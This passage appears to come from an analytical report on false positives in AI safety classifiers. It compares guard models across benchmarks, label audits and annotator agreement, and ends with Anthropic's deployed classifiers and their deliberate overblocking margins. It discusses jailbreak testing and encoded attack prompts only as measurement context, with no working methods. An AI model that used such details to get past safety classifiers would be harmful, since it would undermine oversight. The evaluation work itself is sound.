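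The rest of the drop probably comes from training on two labels. A classifier trained this way learns how likely a text is to break the rules, not how serious the violation would be. An obvious but mild insult can score higher than an ambiguous request for help with a serious crime, and no threshold can reverse that order. Ding's team therefore trained its own model, FlexGuard, to predict severity on a scale from 0 to 100. The team reports that FlexGuard is more accurate and more consistent across the three policies.

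### How labels pass on their errors

Developers often use an existing classifier to label data for a new one. WildGuard took the labels for its 1,888 real user prompts from OpenAI's moderation service. In the same paper, that service has the lowest F1 of the seven tools compared on prompts on ToxicChat (25.4) and the highest on OpenAI's own moderation test (79.0). The service applied OpenAI's policy well, but ToxicChat was labeled under a different policy.

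The low score on ToxicChat mostly reflects misses, so one might expect the labels to teach WildGuard to miss harmful prompts. A rough calculation suggests that more of the errors go the other way. In the original ToxicChat study, 7.1% of prompts were toxic, and the service had a precision of 84% and a recall of 12%. If these rates held for WildGuard's real prompts, the labels would contain two kinds of error:

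- About 150 of the 944 "harmful" prompts would be harmless, which could teach the classifier to produce false positives.
- About 60 of the 944 "harmless" prompts would be harmful, which could teach it to miss similar ones.

The second number is small because harmful prompts are rare, so even a service that misses most of them leaves few among the prompts it passes. The true numbers may differ, since the prompts came from other chatbots and OpenAI may have updated the service. In the ablation described earlier, the real prompts improved WildGuard's score on ToxicChat even with such errors.

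More capable labellers also make mistakes. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) used the language model Haiku to label about 1.25 million online comments and compared its labels with human ones. Haiku flagged 22.3% of the comments, with a recall of 65.1% and an FPR of 18.8%. These figures imply that people had labelled about 7.6% of the comments toxic, and that about 22% of Haiku's flags matched the human labels. A classifier trained on Haiku's labels would therefore get about three times as many "toxic" examples as one trained on the human labels, and most of them would be comments that people had labelled non-toxic.

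Developers can also carry old errors into a new kind of label. To train FlexGuard, Ding and colleagues used a language model to give each text from Aegis 2.0 and WildGuard a severity score, then rescaled the score to fit the range assigned to the dataset's original label, safe or unsafe. The rescaling generally improved agreement with people. But if the original dataset wrongly labelled a harmless prompt as unsafe, the prompt still ended up in the unsafe range, whatever score the language model had given it.

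### The CourtGuard audit

In *CourtGuard*, Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026) checked the labels in samples from several benchmarks. Their system, also called CourtGuard, has one language model argue that a chatbot's answer breaks a written policy, another defend the answer and a third decide. When its decision differed from a benchmark's label, three people reviewed the item, and the researchers changed the label only if all three agreed with CourtGuard. They changed 14.4% of the labels in a sample of 270 items from ToxicChat and 14.7% in a sample from BeaverTails.

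Many of the ToxicChat label changes came from differing definitions. ToxicChat's labels describe the user's message, while CourtGuard judges the answer, so a toxic message with an empty answer was harmful under ToxicChat and safe under CourtGuard. ToxicChat also labels jailbreak attempts separately, and the researchers had to combine both labels into one verdict, even when the chatbot had refused the attempt. The two policies also differed on which sexual content was harmful. Suleymanov's team acknowledges that a changed label doesn't mean the original was wrong. ToxicChat's label may still be better for a classifier that checks only prompts.

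Some BeaverTails labels look more like plain mistakes. The examples it labels unsafe include a factual description of foxglove, a poisonous garden plant, and an answer about whether a pellet gun hurts more than a BB gun. On this benchmark, a classifier that correctly allowed these answers would be marked as missing unsafe content, and a classifier trained on them would learn to flag ordinary facts.

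The table shows how the audit changed the error rates of four systems over all eight benchmarks, which together have 1,785 items.

| System | FPR before | FPR after | Missed before | Missed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 19.6% | 16.6% | 11.8% | 6.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 20.9% | 18.8% | 28.8% | 25.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 8.3% | 5.2% | 31.6% | 26.4% |
| CourtGuard, best version | 15.0% | 11.0% | 13.8% | 7.3% |

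The audit removed 37 of the best CourtGuard version's 145 false positives, or about a quarter. The HaloGuard audit mentioned earlier found that labelling mistakes caused only 3% of apparent false positives. The datasets and policies differ, so neither figure applies everywhere.

The procedure also favours CourtGuard. The reviewers saw only items on which it disagreed with the benchmark, so any label they changed was changed in its favour. They could not correct errors that CourtGuard shared with the benchmark. The other three systems' improvements are more informative, although those systems may also gain from labels that match CourtGuard's policy.

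### When catching more harm raises the measured FPR

Wrong labels set a limit on how low a measured FPR can go. If a share e of the items labelled "harmless" are really harmful, then:

measured FPR = (1 − e) × true FPR + e × recall on the mislabelled items

Suppose 2% of the items labelled harmless are actually harmful, and a classifier catches 90% of them. If its true false positive rate (FPR) is 0.5%, its measured FPR is 2.3%, more than four times the true rate. If the classifier improves and catches all of the mislabelled items, its measured FPR rises to 2.5%. A developer who trusted the labels would conclude that the better classifier flags more harmless text.

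If 2% of the labels are wrong, the errors matter a great deal when a developer wants to show that a classifier flags fewer than one harmless prompt in 1,000, though they would hardly matter at a false positive rate of 20%. To measure such a low rate, the developer would have to review the flagged prompts by hand.

### How often do annotators agree?

Published agreement rates suggest that many labels are close calls. Some teams report the percentage of matching labels. Others report Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

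kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means that people agree no more often than by chance, and 1 means that they always agree.

| Labels | Agreement |
|---|---|
| WildGuard's test, harmful prompts | Kappa 0.55 |
| WildGuard's test, harmful answers | Kappa 0.50 |
| WildGuard's test, refusals | Kappa 0.72 |
| Answers to jailbreaks in the CourtGuard study | Kappa 0.79 |
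| Aegis 2.0, conversations | About 74% |
| BeaverTails, questions with answers | 81.7% |
| ToxicChat, trial round | 96% |
| FlexBench, language model and people, prompts | 69.9% |
| FlexBench, language model and people, answers | 63.2% |

The agreement percentages are hard to compare. In ToxicChat's trial, only about 7% of prompts were toxic, so two people who each labelled a random 7% of prompts as toxic would still agree about 87% of the time. The 96% agreement therefore corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.7. FlexBench's figures are low partly because its labels include both a category and one of five severity levels.

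In WildGuard's test, people agreed more about whether a chatbot had refused than about whether a prompt or answer was harmful. Some of WildGuard's apparent false positives are therefore likely to be prompts the three annotators disagreed on. Rao and colleagues used the majority label and removed items without one. They also checked items where GPT-4 disagreed with the majority, which can catch careless mistakes but can't settle a real dispute about what counts as harm.

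Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, distinguish three reasons for disagreement:

- Annotators may misunderstand the task, for example by judging the whole conversation when they should judge only the answer.
- The policy may be unclear. A ban on offensive language, for instance, may not say whether a teacher can quote it.
- Annotators may understand the policy but hold different values.

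The remedies for disagreement among annotators are better training, a clearer policy and a decision about whose views should count. Labels set by majority vote don't show which of these a dataset needs.

The team built a simple model of each annotator's decisions to tell the reasons apart without asking annotators to explain themselves. It first identified which of 483 concepts, such as ammunition, appeared in each text, then learned how strongly each concept made that annotator answer "unsafe". Comparing these models shows, for example, whether one annotator treats every mention of a weapon as harmful. In tests on language models acting as annotators, these simple models predicted more than 80% of the labels correctly.

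A developer could use the same comparison before training a classifier. If one annotator marks every mention of a weapon as unsafe and the others don't, correcting that annotator's labels would remove a likely source of false positives. If the annotators are evenly split, the developer has to decide what the policy should say about weapons, because changing the share of harmful examples or the threshold would also affect how the classifier handles every other subject.

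## How do existing classifiers compare on the same test prompts?

In most published comparisons, the classifiers with the lowest false positive rates also miss more harmful text than the others. Otherwise, the ranking varies by test, and the same classifier can look lenient in one comparison and strict in another. Few of these differences can be traced to training data, because the classifiers also differ in base model, threshold and policy. However, in one experiment that changed only the training dataset, the false positive rate on the same test rose from 13% to 38%.

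### Four comparisons

Hu drew about 200 items, half of them harmful, from each of seven benchmarks. Four dedicated guards and six general-purpose language models judged the same items from six of the benchmarks. The seventh covers everyday moral judgements, which are outside what the guards are designed to detect.

*TRACE* tested 18 guards on 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese. The harmless prompts come mostly from WildChat, and the harmful ones from S-Eval, a benchmark that wraps harmful requests in ten kinds of attack. Four language models answered the prompts, and three others labelled each prompt, reasoning text and answer by majority vote.

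*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guards on 935 harmful and 510 harmless prompts. Most of the harmful prompts are published jailbreaks, and nearly all the harmless ones come from OpenAssistant, a collection of human conversations.

Artificial Analysis compared classifiers on 7,232 prompts from WildGuard's test set, ToxicChat and XSTest. It partnered with NVIDIA, which makes several of the models tested, but says it did the work independently. It presents its scores as charts and names no overall winner, arguing that the choice depends on which kind of error is worse for a product. Its headline score averages F1 over the three datasets, so XSTest's 450 prompts count as much as ToxicChat's 5,083.

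The table below combines the other three comparisons. Each pair of percentages gives the FPR first and the share of harmful items missed second. A dash means the comparisons give no figure or description.

| Classifier | Known training data | Hu, six benchmarks | Young | *TRACE*, prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Anthropic's conversations, in-house data | 4.8% / 34.5% | 2.7% / 78.2% | More misses |
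| Llama Guard 4 12B | In-house data | – | – | More misses |
| ShieldGemma 9B | Anthropic's conversations, in-house data (10,500 items) | 3.8% / 50.2% | 4.1% / 67.8% | More false positives |
| WildGuard 7B | 86,759 public items, mostly by GPT-4 | 13.1% / 10.9% | 8.2% / 22.0% | More misses |
| Aegis Guard 7B (NVIDIA) | First Aegis dataset | 18.7% / 16.7% | – | – |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B v3 (NVIDIA) | NVIDIA's own dataset (514,617 items) | – | 10.2% / 55.2% | More misses |
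| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B (IBM) | – | – | 12.0% / 22.9% | – |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 1.19 million in-house items | – | 8.8% / 18.0% | – |
| PolyGuard 8B | 1.91 million multilingual items | – | – | 9.1% / 9.6% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B (OpenAI) | In-house data | – | – | More misses |

Young's percentages are the shares of harmless and harmful prompts that each guard got wrong, probably including those where the test software couldn't read the guard's answer. For an older Granite Guardian model, the paper implies an FPR of 34% in one place and gives 25.7% in another. Rates of 8% to 12% are surprisingly high for ordinary requests. The paper describes expert labelling only for its newly written prompts, so some of the OpenAssistant prompts that guards flagged may not have been harmless.

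### Guards and the models they come from

The six general-purpose models in Hu's comparison flagged 32.9% of harmless items on average, more than any of the four guards. Individual rates varied widely. Llama 3.1 8B flagged 82%, while Qwen2.5-7B flagged 16%, less than Aegis Guard.

A more informative comparison is between each guard and a general model from the family it was built on. Each general model's figure below is the average of its rates on the same six benchmarks.

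| General model | FPR / missed | Guard | FPR / missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82% / 9% | Llama Guard 3 8B | 5% / 35% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 28% / 8% | ShieldGemma 9B | 4% / 50% |
| Mistral 7B | 40% / 11% | WildGuard 7B | 13% / 11% |

Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma have far fewer false positives than related general-purpose models but miss far more harm, so much of the reduction could come from flagging less. WildGuard misses the same share of harmful items as Mistral 7B but has a third as many false positives. Flagging less can't explain that, so WildGuard's training must have improved how well it separates harmful from harmless text, at least on these benchmarks. However, two of the six benchmarks favour WildGuard, because one is its own test and some of its training prompts imitate the other, XSTest.

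The general models' false positive rates also depend on which letter stands for which answer. Hu asked the models to choose between A (flag) and B (don't flag). When the letters were swapped, the share of safe XSTest questions that Llama 3.1 flagged fell from 97% to 33%, and Gemma's fell from 34% to 14%. Part of the gap between general models and guards therefore comes from the wording of the test.

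### When a low rate only means fewer flags

Half of Hu's items are harmful, so a perfect classifier would flag 50% of all items. WildGuard flagged 51%, Llama Guard 3 35% and ShieldGemma 27%. A classifier that flags few items will have few false positives even if it is poor at distinguishing harmful items from harmless ones.

ShieldGemma's lower FPR is not evidence that it recognises harmless text better than Llama Guard 3. If an operator ignored a random fifth of Llama Guard 3's flags, its FPR would fall from 4.8% to 3.8% and its miss rate would rise from 34.5% to about 48%, which are almost exactly ShieldGemma's rates.

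OLMo 2 7B, a general model, is a second example. Its false positive rate of 11% is slightly below WildGuard's 13%, but it misses half of the harmful items, while WildGuard misses about a ninth. Choosing between them by false positive rate alone would therefore lead to the wrong model for nearly any purpose.

WildGuard had a lower FPR and fewer misses than Aegis Guard. No other pair among the four guards has a clear winner. The choice between WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 depends on which error matters more, or on how WildGuard would perform with a higher threshold, which can't be determined from these rates.

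A narrow policy can also explain a low rate. Google designed ShieldGemma to detect four categories: sexually explicit content, dangerous content, hate and harassment. ShieldGemma missed most of the harmful items from BeaverTails, which uses 14 categories. An operator who cares only about ShieldGemma's four wouldn't count all of the missed items as errors.

### How ShieldGemma became strict

ShieldGemma has one of the lowest false positive rates (FPRs) in two of the comparisons, but in *TRACE* both of its sizes had a much higher FPR than miss rate. The paper plots these rates without listing them, but we can estimate a minimum FPR for the 9B version from its published F1 score of 0.60. Because a little over half of the scored prompts were harmful and its FPR was above its miss rate, it must have flagged at least 40% of the harmless prompts, about ten times its rate in the other two comparisons.

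For the 2B version, which had an F1 of 0.49, the same calculation gives an FPR above 50% and a recall below that FPR, so it must have flagged a larger share of the harmless prompts than of the harmful ones. The test probably gave ShieldGemma an unsuitable instruction or misread its answers. Another sign of this is that both sizes got identical scores on every group of prompts written in codes such as Base64, which would happen if both flagged everything.

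ShieldGemma takes a written guideline along with each text, and it seems unusually sensitive to the format of the prompt. Young tested five classifiers with seven prompt templates each. The accuracy of ShieldGemma 2B ranged from 48.6% to 69.3% depending on the template, even though its training data was the same in every run. The accuracy of Qwen3Guard 8B varied by only one percentage point.

### Reasoning texts and answers

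Most classifiers tested in *TRACE* did best on prompts and worst on the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. The average F1 was 0.76 for prompts, 0.71 for answers and 0.66 for reasoning. WildGuard fell from 0.86 on prompts to 0.60 on reasoning, and it was one of the classifiers that missed harmful text more often than they flagged harmless text.

Its training set has no reasoning texts, which may explain part of the drop. But YuFeng-XGuard 8B, a guard from Alibaba, had an F1 of 0.84 on reasoning, with an FPR of 15.8% and a miss rate of 13.7%, compared with 14.8% and 10.6% on answers. Reasoning could also cause false positives, since a model may describe a dangerous request at length before refusing it.

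The choice of prompts may have made part of the test easier. Because the attack templates appear mainly in the harmful prompts, a guard that relied on them would score well on this test but might flag harmless role-play elsewhere. Octopus, another guard from Alibaba, was trained on S-Eval itself, but its F1 of 0.83 on prompts was lower than that of several guards trained on other data.

The labels may also favour some guards. Qwen3.5-Plus was one of the three models that voted on the labels, and the best guards, including PolyGuard, YuFeng-XGuard and Qwen3Guard, are all built on earlier Qwen models. These guards may be better classifiers, or they may share some of Qwen3.5-Plus's biases about what counts as harmful.

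### Public prompts and new ones

Developers may have trained guards on published test prompts or close copies. To check whether the guards' accuracy depends on such training, Young compared it on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 newly written ones.

| Guard | Public prompts | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% |
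| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B v3 | 64.8% | 24.1% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 57.5% | 29.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% |

The scores drop mostly because the guards miss more harmful prompts. Only 10 of the 145 new prompts are harmless, so flagging all ten would lower a guard's score by just seven percentage points. Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts but only about a third of the harmful new ones. Ten harmless prompts are too few to show whether any guard flags more harmless text when the prompts are unfamiliar.

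Some of the new prompts are also harmful only under a strict policy. The ten "boundary cases" include "What household chemicals should never be mixed together?" and a question about lockpicking from a locksmith's apprentice. The guards let most of these through, and the paper reports an 88% miss rate for the group, so it must have counted nearly all of them as harmful. Under many policies, letting them through would be correct. Another group includes a prompt from a customer asking for a late refund because a grandmother has died. A shop might want its chatbot to refuse that request, but a general safety classifier has little reason to flag it.

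Young suspects that guards are overfitted to public benchmarks, but acknowledges that the gap between scores on public and new prompts doesn't prove the guards were trained on the test prompts. The new prompts differ from the public ones in style, subject and policy, and any of these differences could lower the scores.

The paper also argues that the size of this gap should be the main measure of a guard. But a guard that guessed at random would get an ideal score on that measure, because its accuracy would be the same on both sets. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B has the smallest gap, but it got about a third of the harmless prompts and half of the harmful ones wrong. It answered the prompt instead of classifying it in 11% of cases, and Nemotron did so in 14%.

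### One method, three datasets

An experiment on a guard called Arbiter gives the clearest evidence of how the training dataset affects the results. In *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) used the same method to train three versions of Arbiter from Llama 3.1 8B, one each on Aegis 2.0, WildGuard's data and ToxicChat. They then ran every version on the test portion of all three datasets. The table gives the FPR, then the miss rate.

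| Trained on | Aegis 2.0 test | WildGuard's test | ToxicChat test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 13.5% / 14.0% | 12.3% / 15.5% | 3.0% / 22.1% |
| WildGuard's data | 38.5% / 7.8% | 6.2% / 13.7% | 5.2% / 12.2% |
| ToxicChat | 12.6% / 26.1% | 6.7% / 36.3% | 2.3% / 9.7% |

The version trained on WildGuard's data has the lowest FPR on WildGuard's test and the highest on the other two, so it is misleading to call it strict or lenient without naming the test.

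Strictness accounts for part of the 38.5%, since the same version also misses the fewest harmful items on the Aegis test. But it can't explain the results on the WildGuard and ToxicChat tests, where the version trained on the matching data has both a lower FPR and fewer misses than the other two. Changing the threshold can't lower both kinds of error at once, so the matching training data must have helped the model separate harmful from harmless items.

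Some of that advantage probably comes from learning the annotators' policy. If the Aegis test set labels ambiguous items as safe, as the training set does, a classifier trained on WildGuard's labels could flag many of those items, and they would be counted as false positives. The experiment also doesn't control for dataset size. ToxicChat has about 5,000 training prompts, a small fraction of the number in WildGuard's data.

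These error rates appear to come from a single training run per dataset. Over three runs, the standard deviation of F1 was at most 1.1 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the large differences.

### What XSTest leaves out

On XSTest, the version of Arbiter trained on WildGuard's data flagged 12 of the 250 safe questions, an FPR of 4.8%, and missed 6 of the 200 unsafe ones. Islam and colleagues conclude that Arbiter shows no tendency to over-refuse, and they treat XSTest as a test from outside the training data. But WildGuard's data includes prompts similar in style to XSTest's, and the same model flagged 38.5% of the harmless prompts in the Aegis test.

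The paper takes its XSTest scores for other guards from earlier work, which reports precision and recall. Based on those figures, Llama Guard 3 8B flagged about 8 of the safe questions, fewer than Arbiter, but missed 40 of the unsafe ones. Llama Guard 4 flagged about 17 safe questions and missed 45 unsafe ones. Arbiter's higher F1 on this test is therefore justified, although Llama Guard 3 has the lower false positive rate.

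### One dataset, several methods

Arbiter's method has the model write a short case for a harmless reading of the prompt, then one for a harmful reading, then a comparison of the two. The model then picks the stronger case, gives the final label and, if the prompt is unsafe, lists the words that make it so.

Islam and colleagues average the error within each part of the output, then add these averages with a weight of 1 for the label and 0.1 for the reasoning. Ordinary training would suit this format badly because it averages the error over every token the model writes. The three pieces of reasoning can take up 88 tokens and the label only one or two, so the label would barely affect the average.

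They also trained other versions on the same WildGuard data, with and without the reasoning and the new weighting. The paper reports F1 scores for these versions, in percent, but no false positive rates.

| Method, trained on WildGuard's data | Aegis 2.0 test | WildGuard's test | ToxicChat test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 81.7 | 88.0 | 71.9 |
| Simple reasoning, ordinary training | 81.0 | 87.4 | 67.4 |
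| Simple reasoning, weighted parts | 81.8 | 89.2 | 65.9 |
| Both sides, ordinary training | 80.3 | 84.0 | 49.9 |
| Both sides, weighted parts (Arbiter) | 81.9 | 88.9 | 68.8 |

Except for arguing both sides with ordinary training, the methods differ by less than two points on the first two tests. On ToxicChat, the version without reasoning did best. Arguing both sides with ordinary training scored 19 points lower than Arbiter on ToxicChat, so a poor match between format and training can greatly reduce performance.

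LR-Guard, from the same team, uses Arbiter as a teacher but doesn't write out its reasoning. It learns 32 special tokens that stand in for the two arguments and the comparison, and processes them in one pass. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* reports that LR-Guard is 19 times as fast as Arbiter when handling one prompt at a time. When trained on WildGuard's data, LR-Guard has an F1 of 88.9 on WildGuard's test, the same as WildGuard and slightly below Arbiter's 89.1.

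The paper lists 13 classifiers trained on either WildGuard's data or Aegis 2.0. They include small models that only classify and models with up to 8 billion parameters that reason in words. The table shows the range of F1 scores in each group.

| Trained on | Aegis 2.0 test | WildGuard's test |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 (six classifiers) | 85.7 to 88.0 | 75.6 to 84.2 |
| WildGuard's data (seven classifiers) | 81.6 to 83.8 | 86.9 to 89.1 |

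On both tests, the worst classifier trained on the matching dataset beat the best one trained on the other dataset, regardless of size or method. The choice of dataset affected the ranking more than the choice of method, though the matching data was closely tied to each test.

Some methods may improve a classifier in ways that F1 doesn't show. Lek and colleagues report that LLaDA-Guard, which was trained on both datasets, has confidence scores that match its accuracy better than Qwen3Guard's do, with an average gap of 9 percentage points instead of 14. More reliable scores make it easier to choose a threshold, but they don't by themselves mean fewer false positives.

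### Does reasoning reduce false positives?

In Hu's comparison, Llama 3.1 8B flagged 85% of harmless items across all seven benchmarks and missed 8% of harmful ones. A version of the same model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek's R1 flagged 17% of harmless items and missed 21% of harmful ones. The combined error fell sharply, but the reasoning version had also received extra training, so the improvement may not come from the reasoning itself.

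Arbiter's results suggest that reasoning helps less in models that have already learned to classify. When trained on Aegis 2.0 or ToxicChat, Arbiter had a higher F1 than the version without reasoning on all three tests, by up to 6 points. When trained on WildGuard's data, the two were close on two tests, and the version without reasoning scored higher on the third. The two versions also differed in weighting, and none of these results separates false positives from misses.

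Arbiter's written reasoning may not always determine its decision. Two people read its reasoning for 200 prompts and found that its comparison of the two sides agreed with its final label in about 85% of cases. Writing the reasoning also makes Arbiter slower, at 0.66 seconds per prompt compared with 0.07 seconds for a classifier without reasoning.

### Models that read the policy

Fine-tuned classifiers such as WildGuard learn one policy from their training labels. Others, including gpt-oss-safeguard, take a written policy with each text, so an operator can try to reduce false positives by editing the policy instead of retraining the model.

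Artificial Analysis wrote a policy for gpt-oss-safeguard that explicitly allows sensitive topics raised for education, news, fiction or prevention, and includes examples such as a parent asking how to protect children from online predators. Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma received shorter instructions with similar exceptions. ShieldGemma's instruction also covered more kinds of harm than the model's four standard categories. These models' scores therefore depend partly on how well Artificial Analysis wrote the policy and instructions.

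The policy can also cause false positives. In *TRACE*, gpt-oss-safeguard flagged a harmless request for an overview of investment products. The benchmark's policy includes a category for reckless financial advice, and the model put general information in that category. A clearer rule might have prevented the flag.

In *TRACE*, gpt-oss-safeguard had more misses than false positives overall, with an F1 of 0.87 on prompts. In the CourtGuard audit described earlier, it had the lowest FPR of the four systems and the highest miss rate. The same tendency thus appeared under two different policies, but neither test shows whether another policy would remove it.

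Comparing gpt-oss-safeguard with gpt-oss, the general model it comes from, could show what the extra training adds. Artificial Analysis tested both, but it gave gpt-oss only a brief instruction and gpt-oss-safeguard a full policy with examples, so any difference between their results could come from the instructions.

### How much of a ranking comes from the data?

The experiments that held the method fixed show that training data can determine which of two classifiers does better on a given test. They don't show that one dataset is best overall, since the classifier trained on each dataset did well on that dataset's own test. They also cover only a few public datasets, while many of the guards in the comparisons were trained at least partly on private data.

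The base model matters too. *TRACE* lists the same kinds of training data for the 1B and 8B versions of Llama Guard 3, but in Young's test the 1B version wrongly flagged 36% of harmless prompts and the 8B version 3%. Islam and colleagues varied the base model while keeping the data and method fixed. With WildGuard's data, replacing Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B or a 3B Llama model changed F1 by about one point or less on the Aegis and WildGuard tests, and by four to five points on ToxicChat. With the much smaller ToxicChat training set, the 3B model scored 20 points lower on the Aegis test than the 8B one. A stronger base model seems to matter most when the training data is limited or unlike the test.

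A classifier trained on more data doesn't always score higher either. YuFeng-XGuard 8B and Qwen3Guard 8B share a base model, but YuFeng-XGuard was trained on 2.80 million examples and Qwen3Guard on 1.19 million. In *TRACE*, their F1 scores on prompts were nearly equal, at 0.883 and 0.884. YuFeng-XGuard scored nine points higher on reasoning and two points higher on answers, but the two models also differed in their labels and training method.

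Llama Guard 3 has a lower FPR than WildGuard, but this evidence doesn't show that its training data is the reason. Its threshold, policy or base model could each account for much of the difference. The improvement from Mistral 7B to WildGuard is better evidence that training has an effect, but it reflects the whole training process, so we can't attribute it to any one part.

None of the four comparisons adjusts the guards to the same FPR before counting their misses. Hu has published each guard's confidence for every item, so other researchers could correct for this in Llama Guard 3, WildGuard, ShieldGemma and Aegis Guard without rerunning the models. To separate the effect of the training data from that of the base model, researchers would need to train a separate copy of the same base model on each data mixture, then test each copy on harmless prompts from a source that none of the mixtures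 used.

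## What happens to false positives once a classifier is deployed?

After launch, a developer can see which harmless requests its classifier blocks and change the threshold, the rules or the training data in response. Anthropic has done this repeatedly with the classifiers for its Claude models. In 2026 it reported about 85% fewer biology interventions for Claude Fable 5, and about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions for the next version. Part of the reduction came from more permissive rules. Anthropic published much less about whether the new classifiers miss more harmful requests.

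### Fewer flags from the same kind of data

Cunningham and colleagues trained their classifiers on synthetic data generated from written rules, as in Anthropic's 2025 system. They mostly changed the system around that data, and three of the changes affect false positives.

The new team used a stricter threshold. It set its classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, while the 2025 team had accepted a rise in refusals of up to 0.5 percentage points on WildChat's longer conversations. The new paper mentions no separate limit for harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as those in OR-Bench.

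The final system also checks suspicious exchanges a second time. A probe that reads the chat model's internal activations checks every exchange and passes about 5.5% to a larger classifier. The system decides using a weighted average of the two scores. Out of a million exchanges, about 55,000 reach the larger classifier and 500 are flagged, so the second stage clears more than 99% of the exchanges it receives. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI also uses two stages, but its first classifier only checks whether a text is about biology.

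When the team set the probe and the separate classifiers to the same refusal rate on WildChat, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests, a weakness the average rate doesn't show. The paper doesn't report the size of the difference or whether the problem remains in the combined system.

The third change concerns training. The probe gives a new score after every token, but each training example has only one label for the whole exchange. Suppose two answers start with the same harmless paragraph and only one of them turns harmful. Ordinary training pulls the score for the shared paragraph towards 50%, because the paragraph appears once under each label. The team instead gives each position t in the answer its own weight:

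w(t) = exp(z(t) / τ) / Σ exp(z(t′) / τ)

Here z is the probe's score in log-odds, the sum runs over all positions, and τ controls how strongly the weight concentrates on the highest scores. The table shows the effect on a harmless answer with four positions, using invented scores and the team's setting of τ = 1.

| Position | Log-odds | Score | Ordinary weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
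| First three | −4 | 2% | 25% each | 0.2% each |
| Fourth | 2 | 88% | 25% | 99% |

The mistake at the fourth position now makes up nearly the whole penalty, which is almost four times as large as under ordinary training. This weighting suits a system that stops an answer at the first flag, since one confident mistake is enough to cut off a harmless answer. In a harmful answer, the same weighting means the probe is barely penalized for giving the harmless opening a low score.

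The team also averages the log-odds over 16 tokens. If the log-odds are 8 for one token in a harmless text and −4 for the other 15, the average is −3.25, which corresponds to a score of about 4%.

At the same refusal rate on WildChat, the probe let through the most jailbreaks with neither the weighting nor the averaging, and the fewest with both. As with the 2025 experiments, the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from lower scores for harmless text.

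### Why the old design has two flag rates

The final system flagged 0.05% of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 during a month-long shadow deployment that began on December 1, 2025. In a shadow deployment, a system normally scores requests without acting on them. The paper compares the final system with three earlier designs.

| System | Production traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack queries |
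|---|---|---|
| Last generation (separate input and output classifiers) | 0.073% | 0.0187 |
| Exchange classifier | 0.038% | 0.0089 |
| Two-stage system without a probe | 0.036% | 0.0088 |
| Final system | 0.050% | 0.0051 |

The paper's text, however, compares the 0.05% with the 0.38% from the 2025 paper. Anthropic's announcement of the work, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, calls this an 87% drop. The drop from the table's 0.073% is 32%. Two of the intermediate designs flagged less than the final one.

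Both older figures describe a pair of separate input and output classifiers, but they come from different systems and measurements. The 0.073% is from the first week of production traffic on the team's own newer version, with the stricter threshold. The 0.38% is the increase in refusals that the original system caused in 5,000 Claude.ai conversations. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between the two figures, since the sampling range for the 0.38% starts at about 0.2%.

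The unit of measurement may also matter, since Cunningham and colleagues count queries, while the 2025 team counted conversations, which can contain several queries. If each conversation had five queries, each with an independent 0.073% chance of being flagged, 0.36% of conversations would contain at least one flagged query. The paper doesn't reconcile the two numbers, but the different thresholds and units could plausibly explain most of the gap.

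The announcement also describes 0.05% as the refusal rate "on harmless queries", but the paper reports it as the flag rate on all traffic. The two rates are probably close because the policy is so narrow.

The final system refused less traffic than the last generation and also let through fewer serious attacks, which raising the threshold alone couldn't achieve. But the evidence on attacks is weak. Testers found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, and they would have found at most one about 12% of the time even if the final system were no more robust than the last generation. The reduction in computing is much clearer, because the final system needs about 3.5% as much as the last generation's classifiers.

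### Fable 5 and the safety margin

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with classifiers for requests involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers instead, and the user sees a notice. After a false positive, the user therefore tends to get a weaker answer rather than a refusal. At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

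The two rates measure different things, so the hundredfold difference from 0.05% is not a like-for-like increase. The new classifiers cover far more subjects, many of the blocks were intentional, and a long session has more chances to be flagged than a single query.

Many of the blocked requests fell within a deliberate safety margin, the range of requests that Anthropic considers probably harmless but blocks anyway. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that a classifier with such a margin lets through only requests that look clearly safe, and that the margin for Fable 5 was much larger than for any earlier model. The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because an attack that gets only slightly past the classifier reaches only low-risk requests.

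In a later post, Anthropic sorted cybersecurity requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, developing malware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block until the company can better identify trustworthy users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can also find | Allow many, but block a large share as a safety margin |
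| Benign use | Debugging, fixing known flaws, incident response, teaching | Allow |

Anthropic calls blocks in the last row likely false positives. Blocks in the third row are harder to label, because a user whose harmless scan is blocked would call that a false positive, but the classifier is doing what its developer intended. Any count of false positives for Fable 5 therefore depends on whether it includes those in the third row.

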